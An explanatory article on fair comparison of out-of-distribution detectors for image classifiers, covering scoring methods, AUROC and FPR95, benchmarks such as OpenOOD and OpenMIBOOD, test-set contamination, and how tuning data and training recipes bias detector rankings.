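# How to compare out-of-distribution detection methods fairly

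## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most work on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes. These networks have no output for "none of these", so one trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign a chest X-ray to one of the ten, often with high confidence. An OOD detector gives each input a score for how much it differs from the training data. When the score is high, the system can discard the prediction or hand the case to a person. Researchers have proposed dozens of detectors, and comparing them requires inputs whose origin is known.

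The classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute for this check. Its last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the predicted digit got an average probability of 91%. Unfamiliar real images can also get high probabilities. For *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. Its "grasper" predictions had a mean probability of 79% on ordinary frames and 94% on frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs, which showed instruments absent from its training data. Filtering out low-confidence predictions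 would therefore tend to remove the ordinary frames first.

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source and classes as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from them in class, in appearance or in both. Each benchmark decides which differences count, so a change in appearance that leaves the correct label the same can be ID in one benchmark and OOD in another. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with shared code for 40 methods, treats a car as OOD for an animal classifier but a blurred dog as ID, since the right label is still "dog". *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts photographs of skin lesions as OOD when someone has drawn on the skin in ink, even though the possible diagnoses are the same. It does so because purple ink lowered its classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage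 points.

### A score and a threshold

A detector is a rule that gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$ for how unlike the training data it is. A deployed system flags $x$ as OOD when $S(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a chosen threshold. Users usually set $\lambda$ without OOD data, by scoring a batch of ID inputs and picking the value below which, say, 95% of the scores fall. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a typical example, sorts the $n$ ID scores in ascending order and takes the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of false alarms. With 1,000 ID inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda$ is the 950th score.

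Many papers define the score the other way round, so that a high score means the input resembles the training data. Flipping the sign converts between the two conventions. In the formulas below, a high score always means the input is unlike the training data.

### Four detectors and their settings

**Maximum softmax probability** is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. If $p_j(x)$ is the probability of class $j$,

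$$S(x) = 1 - \max_j p_j(x).$$

An input with class probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 scores 0.10; one with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 scores 0.60. There is nothing to set.

**ReAct** acts on the penultimate layer, the last layer of activations before the one that produces the class scores. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that OOD images drive a few units in this layer to unusually high values, which then inflate the logits. Their remedy is to clip every activation $h_i(x)$ at a ceiling $c$ and recompute the logits from the clipped values:

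$$\bar h_i(x) = \min(h_i(x), c), \qquad f(x) = W^\top \bar h(x) + b,$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the network's last layer. With $c = 1$, activations of 0.5, 0.8 and 6.0 become 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. Any score based on logits can follow; the default is the energy score, $S(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, which has no settings of its own. The user chooses $c$ through a percentile of the activations on ID data. At the 90th percentile, nine ID activations in ten lie below the ceiling.

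**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an input lies from the nearest class, in units of the spread of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the activations $f_\ell(x)$ at a layer $\ell$, compute the mean $\mu_j$ of each class over the $N$ training inputs, and estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share:

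$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \sum_{i:\,y_i=j} (f_\ell(x_i)-\mu_j)(f_\ell(x_i)-\mu_j)^\top,$$

$$S(x) = \min_j\, (f_\ell(x)-\mu_j)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f_\ell(x)-\mu_j).$$

The inverse covariance rescales distances according to how much the training data vary in each direction. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25. An input two units from the class mean along the first feature scores $2^2/4 = 1$, while an input two units away along the second scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$, because training data rarely lie that far from the mean in that direction. The means and covariance can be computed from any layer, so the choice of layer is a setting of the method.

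**K-nearest neighbours** drops the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each activation vector to length one, $z = f_\ell(x)/\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert$, and store these vectors for the training set. The score is the distance from the new input to its $k$-th closest stored vector:

$$S(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

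The choice of $k$ can change which of two inputs looks more out-of-distribution. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of input A are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and those of input B are at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. B looks more out-of-distribution with $k=1$, but A does with $k=3$. The original paper used the penultimate layer and tried ten values of $k$ from 1 to 5,000, but the formula works at any layer.

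A configuration is one complete choice of a detector's settings, including its layer. "Mahalanobis distance at layer 12" is a configuration; "Mahalanobis distance" is a family of them. The search space is the set of configurations tried for a detector, and the search budget is the number of configurations, or the computing time, allowed to each. Anthony and colleagues list what they tried on two networks, the small convolutional network ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32:

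| Detector | Settings varied | Configurations, ResNet-18 | Configurations, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | none | 1 | 1 |
| ReAct | percentile (4 values) | 4 | 4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | layer | 66 | 139 |
| K-nearest neighbours | layer, $k$ (5 values) | 330 | 695 |

The methods in the last two rows have more possible configurations on a deeper network, because there are more layers to choose from. To get more configurations from ReAct, a user has to try more closely spaced percentiles.

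All four are post-hoc detectors, which apply to an already trained model without changing it. Other methods retrain the model. Rotation prediction, for example, also trains the network to recognise how many quarter-turns an image has been rotated, and outlier exposure adds outlier images to the training data and penalises confident predictions on them. Retraining produces a different classifier, which may be less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the standard network of Zhang and colleagues classified 77.25% of images correctly, and adding a post-hoc detector left that accuracy unchanged. The network trained with the contrastive method CSI classified 61.60% correctly. Other methods don't use the classifier at all and train a separate model, for example one that reconstructs images and flags those it reconstructs badly.

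Among post-hoc methods, confidence-based detectors score inputs from the model's outputs or its penultimate layer, and feature-based detectors score them from activations inside the network, often at a layer the user chooses. Maximum softmax probability and ReAct are confidence-based, while Mahalanobis distance and k-nearest neighbours are feature-based. Nearest neighbours at the penultimate layer would fit either description, but Anthony and colleagues classify it as feature-based because the user can choose the layer. They classify ViM, which combines logits with a distance in feature space, as confidence-based, whereas Gutbrod and colleagues call it a hybrid.

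### AUROC and FPR95

The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%.

Suppose three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Pairing each OOD input with each ID input gives nine pairs. The OOD input at 0.4 scores higher than only the ID input at 0.1, while those at 0.7 and 0.9 score higher than all three ID inputs. The OOD input scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so AUROC is $7/9$, or 77.8%. A tied pair would count as half.

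This sum depends only on the order of the scores. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object to that on practical grounds. A detector with a very narrow gap between its ID and OOD scores gets the same 100% as one with a wide gap, even though the narrow gap makes it much harder to pick a safe threshold.

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%, and lower is better. Its value depends on which class is called "positive", and papers disagree on this. With three inputs per class, a true-positive rate of at least 95% means getting all three right. If OOD is positive, the threshold must drop to 0.4 to catch every OOD input, and two of the three ID inputs then raise false alarms, so the false-positive rate is 67%. If ID is positive, the threshold must sit just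 above 0.6 so that every ID input passes, and one of the three OOD inputs passes too, so the rate is 33%. The detector and the scores are the same in both cases. AUROC stays at $7/9$ either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted, because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

Papers differ on which class they treat as positive. Zhang and colleagues use OOD. The nearest-neighbour paper, Lee and colleagues, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) use ID, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that never specify. Sometimes the stated convention does not match the reported numbers. Gutbrod and colleagues declare OOD positive, then define FPR95 as the false-positive rate when 95% of the ID data are correctly classified. By that definition, every detector would score 5%, because the false positives would be the remaining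 ID data. Their averages run from 12% to 93%, so the figure must be the share of OOD inputs classified as ID.

The share of OOD images a detector misses often makes it look worse than its AUROC does. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector that refines the softmax probability, on a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They used one threshold, which let 95% of the ID images pass. ODIN missed 4% of the images from Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects), 11% of the scenes in LSUN and 51% of the house numbers in SVHN, where its AUROC was 89.90%.

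### Near-OOD, far-OOD and the three kinds of data

As that spread suggests, a detector's result depends heavily on which OOD data it faces. Benchmarks therefore divide OOD datasets into near-OOD, which is hard to tell from ID data, and far-OOD, which is easy to tell from it. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sort the datasets by content, with other photographs of objects as near and digits, textures and landscapes as far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that they could not find a clear division by content, so they sorted the datasets by how well detectors did on them. "Far" on ImageNet therefore means only that detectors did well. Maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 76.02% on ImageNet's near group and 85.23% on its far group.

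Gutbrod and colleagues give medical examples. For a classifier that separates healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans, near-OOD includes brains with stroke lesions or tumours and CT scans of the same patients, and far-OOD consists of scans of hearts and abdomens. Far-OOD images are not always easier to detect. In the gallbladder benchmark, where far-OOD means bowel polyps and eye surgery, the AUROC of k-nearest neighbours fell from 55.44% on near-OOD to 37.75% on far-OOD. A value below 50% means that the detector more often than not gave an OOD image a lower OOD score than an in-distribution image.

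A comparison also splits its data by purpose. Training data are used to fit the classifier, and post-hoc detectors usually also take their class means, covariance matrix or stored neighbours from them. Validation data are used to choose configurations, and test data are used to compute the reported results. The CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has 50,000 training images, 1,000 ID validation images and 9,000 ID test images. Its validation OOD data, the OOD examples used to choose configurations and kept out of the final test, are 1,000 images from 20 categories of Tiny ImageNet. The OOD test data are six other sets of images, including the rest of Tiny ImageNet.

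Validation selection means choosing a configuration without looking at test results. Oracle selection means choosing the configuration that scores best on the test data, as several well-known papers did. Selection bias is the amount by which a result chosen for being the best overstates performance on new data.

A detector's settings can change its results substantially. In the ReAct paper, Sun and colleagues varied the clipping percentile on an ImageNet classifier and averaged AUROC over four OOD datasets. The average was 86.17% without clipping. Clipping at the 90th percentile raised it to 92.95%, but clipping at the 65th lowered it to 74.14% and at the 10th to 57.55%. Lee and colleagues found something similar with an optional step, a small perturbation of the input before scoring. At a threshold that let 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass, the perturbation raised the share of house-number images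 their detector caught from 54.51% to 92.26%.

In the table above, ReAct has four possible configurations, k-nearest neighbours has 330, and maximum softmax probability has one. A ranking of the three therefore depends on both the detectors and the rule used to choose a configuration for each.

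## Fixing the detectors, trained models and test data

Before searching over settings, researchers have to decide which detectors to compare, what data each may use, which trained classifiers to run them on and which OOD images to test them with. Each decision can favour one kind of detector, and these decisions have long varied from paper to paper. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers from the main machine-learning and computer-vision conferences and found no consistent pattern. Some papers used OOD images with obvious resizing artefacts, which a detector can pick up regardless of what the image shows. Others trained or tuned their detectors on the OOD test data.

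### OpenOOD and the lack of a single winner

OpenOOD is the main attempt to standardize these decisions for all researchers. Yang, Wang and colleagues presented the first version in *OpenOOD* (2022). Zhang and colleagues followed with version 1.5 in 2023 and last revised their paper in December 2024. Its four standard benchmarks are named after their ID data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that needs less compute. Each has fixed near-OOD and far-OOD test sets. The benchmarks cover about 40 methods, of which 20 are post-hoc detectors and most of the others change how the classifier is trained. Version 1 reported a single training run per method, while version 1.5 averages three, except on ImageNet-1K, where the post-hoc detectors run on ready-made networks.

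No method was best on every benchmark. ASH, a post-hoc detector that removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest, led on ImageNet-1K with an AUROC of 78.17% on near-OOD data and 95.74% on far-OOD data. On CIFAR-10 it scored 75.27% on near-OOD data, which put it 16th of the 20 post-hoc detectors, and 78.49% on far-OOD data. K-nearest neighbours ranked first of the 20 on CIFAR-10's near-OOD data, with 90.64%, but 15th of 19 on ImageNet-1K's, with 71.10%. A paper that used only one of these benchmarks could have recommended either detector, depending on which benchmark it used.

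Development of the benchmark has slowed since then. OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the project's official page, hosts six leaderboards, and its latest announcement is from June 2023. GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the project's code page from June 2026, lists version 1.5 as the latest release, although the code now covers more than 60 methods. A comment in the page's source text is a call for collaborators on a version 2.0 that would cover language and multimodal models, but that version had not been released by then.

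Newer benchmarks apply the idea to other kinds of data. *MOOD* (2026) tests 17 post-hoc detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, and concludes that existing detectors largely fail to transfer. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) uses a single evaluation pipeline for OpenOOD, OpenMIBOOD's medical benchmarks and a newer image benchmark, ICONIC-444.

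### Which detectors to include

The rule for including detectors should be written down before anyone sees results. Zhang and colleagues gave priority to methods that had public code and came from leading conferences and journals. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but it probably also favours detectors that suit the popular benchmarks, since good results on those benchmarks help a paper get accepted. They left out detectors based on generative models, which would have needed their own architectures and training procedures.

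Including several variants of one method can also make a comparison unfair, because the method gets more chances to finish first even if its variants are no better on average. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 post-hoc detectors on eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, and a member of the Mahalanobis family came first on six of them. That family had four entries: the ordinary distance, a relative version that also uses a distance to the training data as a whole, and a version of each that first scales the activations to length one. K-nearest neighbours had only one entry. One remedy is to treat the variants as configurations of a single detector and choose among them on validation data.

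The list should also name the code used for each detector. GRAM, which looks for unusual correlations between activations at several layers, came 16th of 19 on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD data in Zhang and colleagues' results. But in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ranked it among the best of 21 detectors. According to the paper's supplement, they chose a modified copy of the OpenOOD code because its version of GRAM follows the original implementation and reads intermediate layers. Their networks and OOD data also differed from those of Zhang and colleagues, so the code may explain only part of GRAM's higher ranking.

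### What each detector may see

Mahalanobis distance and k-nearest neighbours need the training images, while maximum softmax probability does not. A hospital, for example, may be unable to share those images. Allowing access to ID training data therefore favours feature-based detectors, but many of them cannot be included in the comparison without it.

Methods that train on outlier images can also gain an advantage when those images resemble the OOD test images. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reached 88.30% on near-OOD, against 80.27% for maximum softmax probability on an ordinary network. Its training outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD, where the test images looked quite different from the outliers, it reached 81.41%, slightly below k-nearest neighbours at 82.40%. The problem was worse in the first version of OpenOOD, where some outlier classes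 were also OOD test classes. Zhang and colleagues admit that this turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 keeps the classes separate.

Some detectors fit part of their scoring rule to OOD examples. The multi-layer detector of Lee and colleagues, for instance, learns a weight for each layer from ID and OOD images. Such detectors are usually tested on other images from the same OOD dataset. This prevents them from scoring well by memorising images, but they can still learn to recognise the dataset, perhaps by its image quality or typical backgrounds. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) describes a stricter check that fits the detectors on some OOD datasets and tests them on one not used for fitting. Recognising the dataset accounted for most of the performance measured by the usual check.

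A classifier's pre-training can also expose it to the test classes. Some of the classifiers in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* had been trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that is also the source of SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this by using only networks trained on ImageNet-1K. It is simplest to rank detectors only against others with the same access to data, as Zhang and colleagues do by separately listing methods that train on outliers.

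### The trained model

The model's architecture alone can change how detectors rank. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct, the two best post-hoc detectors on the convolutional network ResNet-50, did much worse on vision transformers, while the relative version of Mahalanobis distance did much better on transformers than on ResNet-50. They suspect that researchers have designed most post-hoc detectors around convolutional networks.

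Networks with the same architecture and recipe still differ between training runs because each starts from different random weights. Over three runs on CIFAR-10's near-OOD data, the standard deviation of AUROC was 0.20 points for k-nearest neighbours and 2.40 points for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN by an average of 1.33 points on the same data, so a single run could easily reverse their ranking. Using only one seed favours whichever detector happens to suit the network it produces.

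To study the effect of the training recipe alone, Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The eight OOD test sets covered near-OOD, far-OOD, "extreme" OOD such as handwritten digits, and artificial images that mimic faults such as sensor failures. The table gives each network's AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD sets.

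| Training recipe | ID accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.19% | 89.07% |
| AugMix (blends images with altered copies) | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| TorchVision 2 (CutMix and several other techniques) | 80.92% | 74.33% |
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55% | 70.62% |

The most accurate of the 56 networks, TorchVision 2, was among the worst for OOD detection. If a comparison names its model only as "ResNet-50", its results could differ by almost 15 points depending on which ResNet-50 it used. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) reports the same pattern in the pretrained networks in the torchvision library, whose later versions are more accurate but worse at OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training recipes that compress the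 network's activations and narrow the range of its highest logits, so that ID and OOD scores overlap more.

The recipe also affects detectors unequally, which matters more when comparing them. Suppose detector A scores 90% on one network and 70% on another, while detector B scores 70% and 90%. Both detectors average 80%, as do both networks, so all the variation comes from how they are paired, which statisticians call an interaction. When Krumpl and colleagues divided up the variation in their AUROC results, the category of OOD data accounted for 34.22%, the interaction between network and detector for 21.05%, the network alone for 9.69%, and the detector alone for 7.08%. The interaction's share rose to about a third when they left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors struggle.

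SCALE, a relative of ASH, had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all performed at or near their best on the standard network, probably because their designers developed them on it. GRAM had an average rank of 6.54 but was steadier: its AUROC averaged only 1.74% below its result on the standard network. Testing on the standard network alone therefore favours detectors that depend on particular activation patterns, such as a few unusually high values. Detectors based on distances or on statistics of the features tend to perform more consistently when the training recipe changes.

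This is also why Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors instead of keeping their default settings. Defaults usually come from experiments on standard networks, so keeping them could make a detector look fragile when it only needed a different percentile. The 21% interaction remained after retuning, so outdated defaults are unlikely to be its main cause. The study covers only one architecture in depth, although a smaller experiment on vision transformers supported its main findings. A comparison used to support general claims should include at least one network trained with heavy augmentation or regularisation, but if the goal is to choose a detector for a particular product, the comparison can use that product's own network.

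### The OOD test sets

OpenMIBOOD shows how much a ranking can change when both the ID and the OOD data differ. Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 datasets across three medical classification tasks. Besides the gallbladder videos and brain scans described in the previous section, they used microscope images of tumour tissue, where the classifier must distinguish dividing cells from lookalikes and background. The table compares their near-OOD averages with the near-OOD results of Zhang and colleagues.

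| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K | OpenMIBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.17% | 57.57% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 77.38% | 58.67% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03% | 76.02% | 53.19% |
| ViM | 88.68% | 72.08% | 80.74% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 90.64% | 71.10% | 71.58% |
| Mahalanobis distance (penultimate layer) | 84.20% | 55.44% | 78.61% |

Among these six, Mahalanobis distance ranked last on ImageNet-1K but second on the medical data, while ASH fell from first to fifth. A multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance ranked first in the full medical ranking with 96.14%, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading because the method responds strongly to differences in appearance.

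The medical average hides large differences between tasks. Mahalanobis distance beat maximum softmax probability by 43 points on the brain scans and 26 on the gallbladder videos, but by only 7 on the tumour cells. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than photographs and fall into fewer classes, so their features form tighter clusters. The standard deviation of pixel intensity was about 0.15 in two of their ID datasets and 0.226 in ImageNet. They leave testing this explanation to future research. Their results suggest that medical test sets of this kind favour feature-based detectors and that ImageNet favours detectors that use logits.

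The selection of OOD images can also favour particular detectors. ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 assigned to ImageNet classes with high confidence. Maximum softmax probability is bound to do badly on them, at least with that network, because they were chosen from the images on which this detector fails. Zhang and colleagues exclude the dataset for this reason.

Small test sets add random error. If a detector wrongly accepts a share $p$ of all possible OOD images, the share measured on a random sample of $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k, two standard errors can be as much as 3.9 percentage points. The best detector on that dataset beat the runner-up by only 2.1 points on ResNet-50. Detectors tested on the same images share some of the error, so the comparison between them can be more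 precise than either detector's measured share, but a 2.1-point gap still needs checking.

### Contaminated test sets

An OOD test set is contaminated if it contains images of ID classes. For example, if street scenes serve as OOD data for a classifier that recognises cars, a detector that correctly accepts a picture of a car is counted as missing an OOD image.

Let $c$ be the share of the OOD test set that really shows ID classes, $f$ the share of genuine OOD images that a detector accepts, and $a$ the share of the contaminating images that it accepts. With ID as the positive class, the measured FPR95 is

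$$(1-c)f + ca.$$

Suppose 10% of the OOD test set is contaminated. Detector A accepts 5% of the genuine OOD images and 95% of the contaminating ones, so its measured FPR95 is $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 95\% = 14\%$. Detector B accepts 8% of the genuine OOD images but only 50% of the contaminating ones, perhaps because they come from a different source than the training images, so its measured FPR95 is $0.9 \times 8\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 12.2\%$. B appears better although it misses more genuine OOD images. Contamination can thus favour detectors that react to an image's source rather than its content.

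Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected samples from popular OOD datasets for ImageNet and found images of ImageNet classes in them. They built a replacement called NINCO and checked its 5,879 images by hand. Many detectors worked better than researchers had thought, because some of the OOD images they had supposedly missed were ID images they had correctly accepted.

Results from Rozumnyi and colleagues on a recent classifier, EVA02-L, give a rough idea of how much cleaning the test data matters. On eleven full OOD datasets, the best detector for each had an FPR95 between 1.2% and 48.2%, with an average of 22.6%. On a combined set of 2,715 images that passed the checks of Bitterwolf and colleagues, the best detector had an FPR95 of 12.2%. Cleaning doesn't account for all of this drop, because the combined set uses only samples from the eleven datasets, in different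 proportions. Even so, four of the five OOD test sets in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, all except NINCO, come from those eleven collections. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scene collection Places365.

ID test sets can be contaminated too, with images that belong to none of the ID classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators examined each image using reverse image search and descriptions from a language model. They found that 655 showed something outside the ImageNet classes, such as a freshwater fish (a Denison barb) labelled "electric ray". Another 962 showed an ImageNet class, and 980 remained unclear.

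The 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set. A detector is right to flag them, but a benchmark that uses the original labels counts each flag as a false alarm. The usual threshold rejects 5% of ID images, and the 655 would make up about a quarter of those if a detector gave them all the highest OOD scores. The effect is smaller in practice, because the best detector on EVA02-L caught only 35% of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues removed both the 655 and the unclear images from their ID test data, and other comparisons on ImageNet could do the same.

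### Whether a change of appearance counts as OOD

Cleaning a test set requires deciding which images belong in it, and researchers disagree about images that look different from the training data but show a familiar class. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurred dog as ID, arguing that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call it something new. Systems also tend to withhold predictions on flagged inputs, so flagging the blurred dog may well discard a correct answer. Their "full-spectrum" benchmarks therefore add corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the ImageNet classes to the ID test set. A good detector should accept these images and still flag new classes.

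Most detectors did much worse under the full-spectrum definition of in-distribution (ID) data than under the standard one. On ImageNet-1K's near-OOD data, maximum softmax probability fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. GradNorm, which scores an input by the gradients of the network's last layer, fell less, from 72.96% to 62.70%, so it went from about 3 points behind maximum softmax probability to about 2 points ahead.

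Gutbrod and colleagues argue that detectors should be able to recognise such shifts, at least in medicine. Hospitals often have too little training data to build a classifier that works on every scanner, so a warning about an unfamiliar scanner may be more useful than an attempt to diagnose from its images. They also object to merging shifted and ordinary ID images, because the resulting score depends on both how well the detector works and how well the classifier copes with change. They count CT scans of their MRI patients as near-OOD because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, even though the diagnosis is the same.

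Zhang and colleagues' results give this objection some support. Their standard ResNet-50 classified 76.18% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but only 54.35% of the full-spectrum ID set, which includes those images. Its accuracy on the shifted images alone must have been even lower, so many of the predictions that a flag would have discarded were wrong.

Which detector does better depends on how OOD is defined. On brain scans from another scanner or another type of MRI, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 96.31% for telling the shifted scans from ordinary ones, while maximum softmax probability had 36.95%. Mahalanobis distance is therefore excellent if the shifted scans count as OOD, but it raises a great many false alarms if they count as ID.

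Defining OOD by whether the classifier gets the answer wrong favours confidence-based detectors. When Krumpl and colleagues used detectors to separate correct from incorrect predictions on ID images, maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 84.75%, k-nearest neighbours 63.15% and GRAM 50.03%, which is about chance level.

The right definition depends on what happens to a flagged input. If the system discards its prediction, it makes sense to accept a blurred image of a dog that the classifier still classifies correctly. If a radiologist reviews flagged scans, flagging those from an unfamiliar scanner may be worth the extra work. A general-purpose comparison can serve both kinds of user by reporting detection results for appearance shifts and new classes separately, along with the classifier's accuracy on the shifted images.

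## Which data may be used to choose settings

Researchers choose a detector's settings by trying several configurations on data they know to be ID or OOD. ID data are easy to find, but OOD data are harder because a detector is supposed to catch inputs that nobody collected in advance. The more the tuning data resemble the test data, the better the reported results tend to be, and detectors with many settings usually gain the most. The table lists five options for tuning data, starting with the one that reveals the most about the test.

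| Data used to choose settings | What this assumes about deployment |
|---|---|
| The OOD test sets themselves | Users already have labelled examples of the inputs the detector will meet |
| Held-out images from the same datasets | Users have examples from every source of OOD inputs, such as a second hospital's scanner |
| Different OOD datasets | Users have some OOD examples, and settings that suit these also suit unfamiliar ones |
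| Artificial OOD data, such as noise | Users have no real OOD examples, but artificial ones call for similar settings |
| ID data alone | Users have only ID data, and future OOD inputs will resemble classes left out of training |

### The test datasets and held-out parts of them

Some recent papers still use oracle selection. For each type of OOD artefact they studied, Anthony and colleagues kept the setting with the highest mean performance. This shows what a detector could achieve if its user knew in advance what to look for, but it overstates what a user without that knowledge would get. Researchers can also use oracle selection to deliberately favour the methods they are comparing against. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* introduces a detector with no tunable constants and compares it with four others whose constants were set on the test data. If the new detector still wins, poor tuning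 of the others cannot explain the result.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept their tuning images out of the test but took both from the same datasets. Their detector, ODIN, has two settings. The first is a temperature $T$, which divides the logits $f_i(x)$ before the softmax:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x)/T)}.$$

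The second setting is the size $\varepsilon$ of a small change to every pixel, made in the direction that raises the highest class probability. This change often affects ID images more than OOD images, which widens the gap between their scores. Liang and colleagues tried 10 temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$, a total of 210 configurations. For each OOD dataset, they held out 1,000 images, picked the configuration with the lowest FPR95 on those images, and tested it on the rest.

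ODIN therefore used separate settings for each test dataset. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, for example, $\varepsilon$ was 0.0018 for LSUN scenes shrunk to fit the network and 0.0038 for patches cropped from the same scenes. A deployed detector can't switch settings like this, because it would have to know which dataset an image came from before deciding whether the image was OOD.

Lee and colleagues did the same for their multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, using 1,000 validation images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets. They also used these images to fit the weight of each layer, so their detector learned more from the OOD data than ODIN did. Zhang and colleagues cite both papers as examples of tuning on test samples, and created separate validation data for OpenOOD v1.5 to avoid overoptimistic results.

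OpenMIBOOD's medical benchmarks use a milder version of the practice. Gutbrod and colleagues split each OOD dataset into validation and test parts, then tuned each detector on the pooled validation parts of all near-OOD datasets within a benchmark. Each detector gets one configuration per benchmark, which a real system could use. But the near-OOD results, on which they rank the detectors, still come from datasets that were also used for tuning, unlike the far-OOD results.

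This may have helped the top-ranked detector, the multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance, since its layer weights also depend on OOD images. But it can't easily explain the detector's whole lead. The detector's AUROC was at least 98.5% on all three far-OOD groups, so if the weights came from the pooled near-OOD images, they worked well on other datasets too.

### Why holding out images is not enough

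*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* measures how much recognising the dataset inflates results. It fits each scoring rule twice, once on half the images of an OOD dataset and once on images from the other OOD datasets, then tests both versions on the remaining half of the first dataset. The table shows the average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. All the rules use distances to the class means or the features used to compute those distances.

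| What is fitted on OOD data | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, other datasets | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| 13 weights on summaries of the distances | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| One weight per feature | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

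On CIFAR-100, the most flexible rule ranks first by nine points when tuned on the test dataset, but last when tuned on other datasets, six points below the rule with nothing to fit. Tuning every detector on held-out parts of the test datasets therefore favours flexible detectors, even though it treats all detectors alike.

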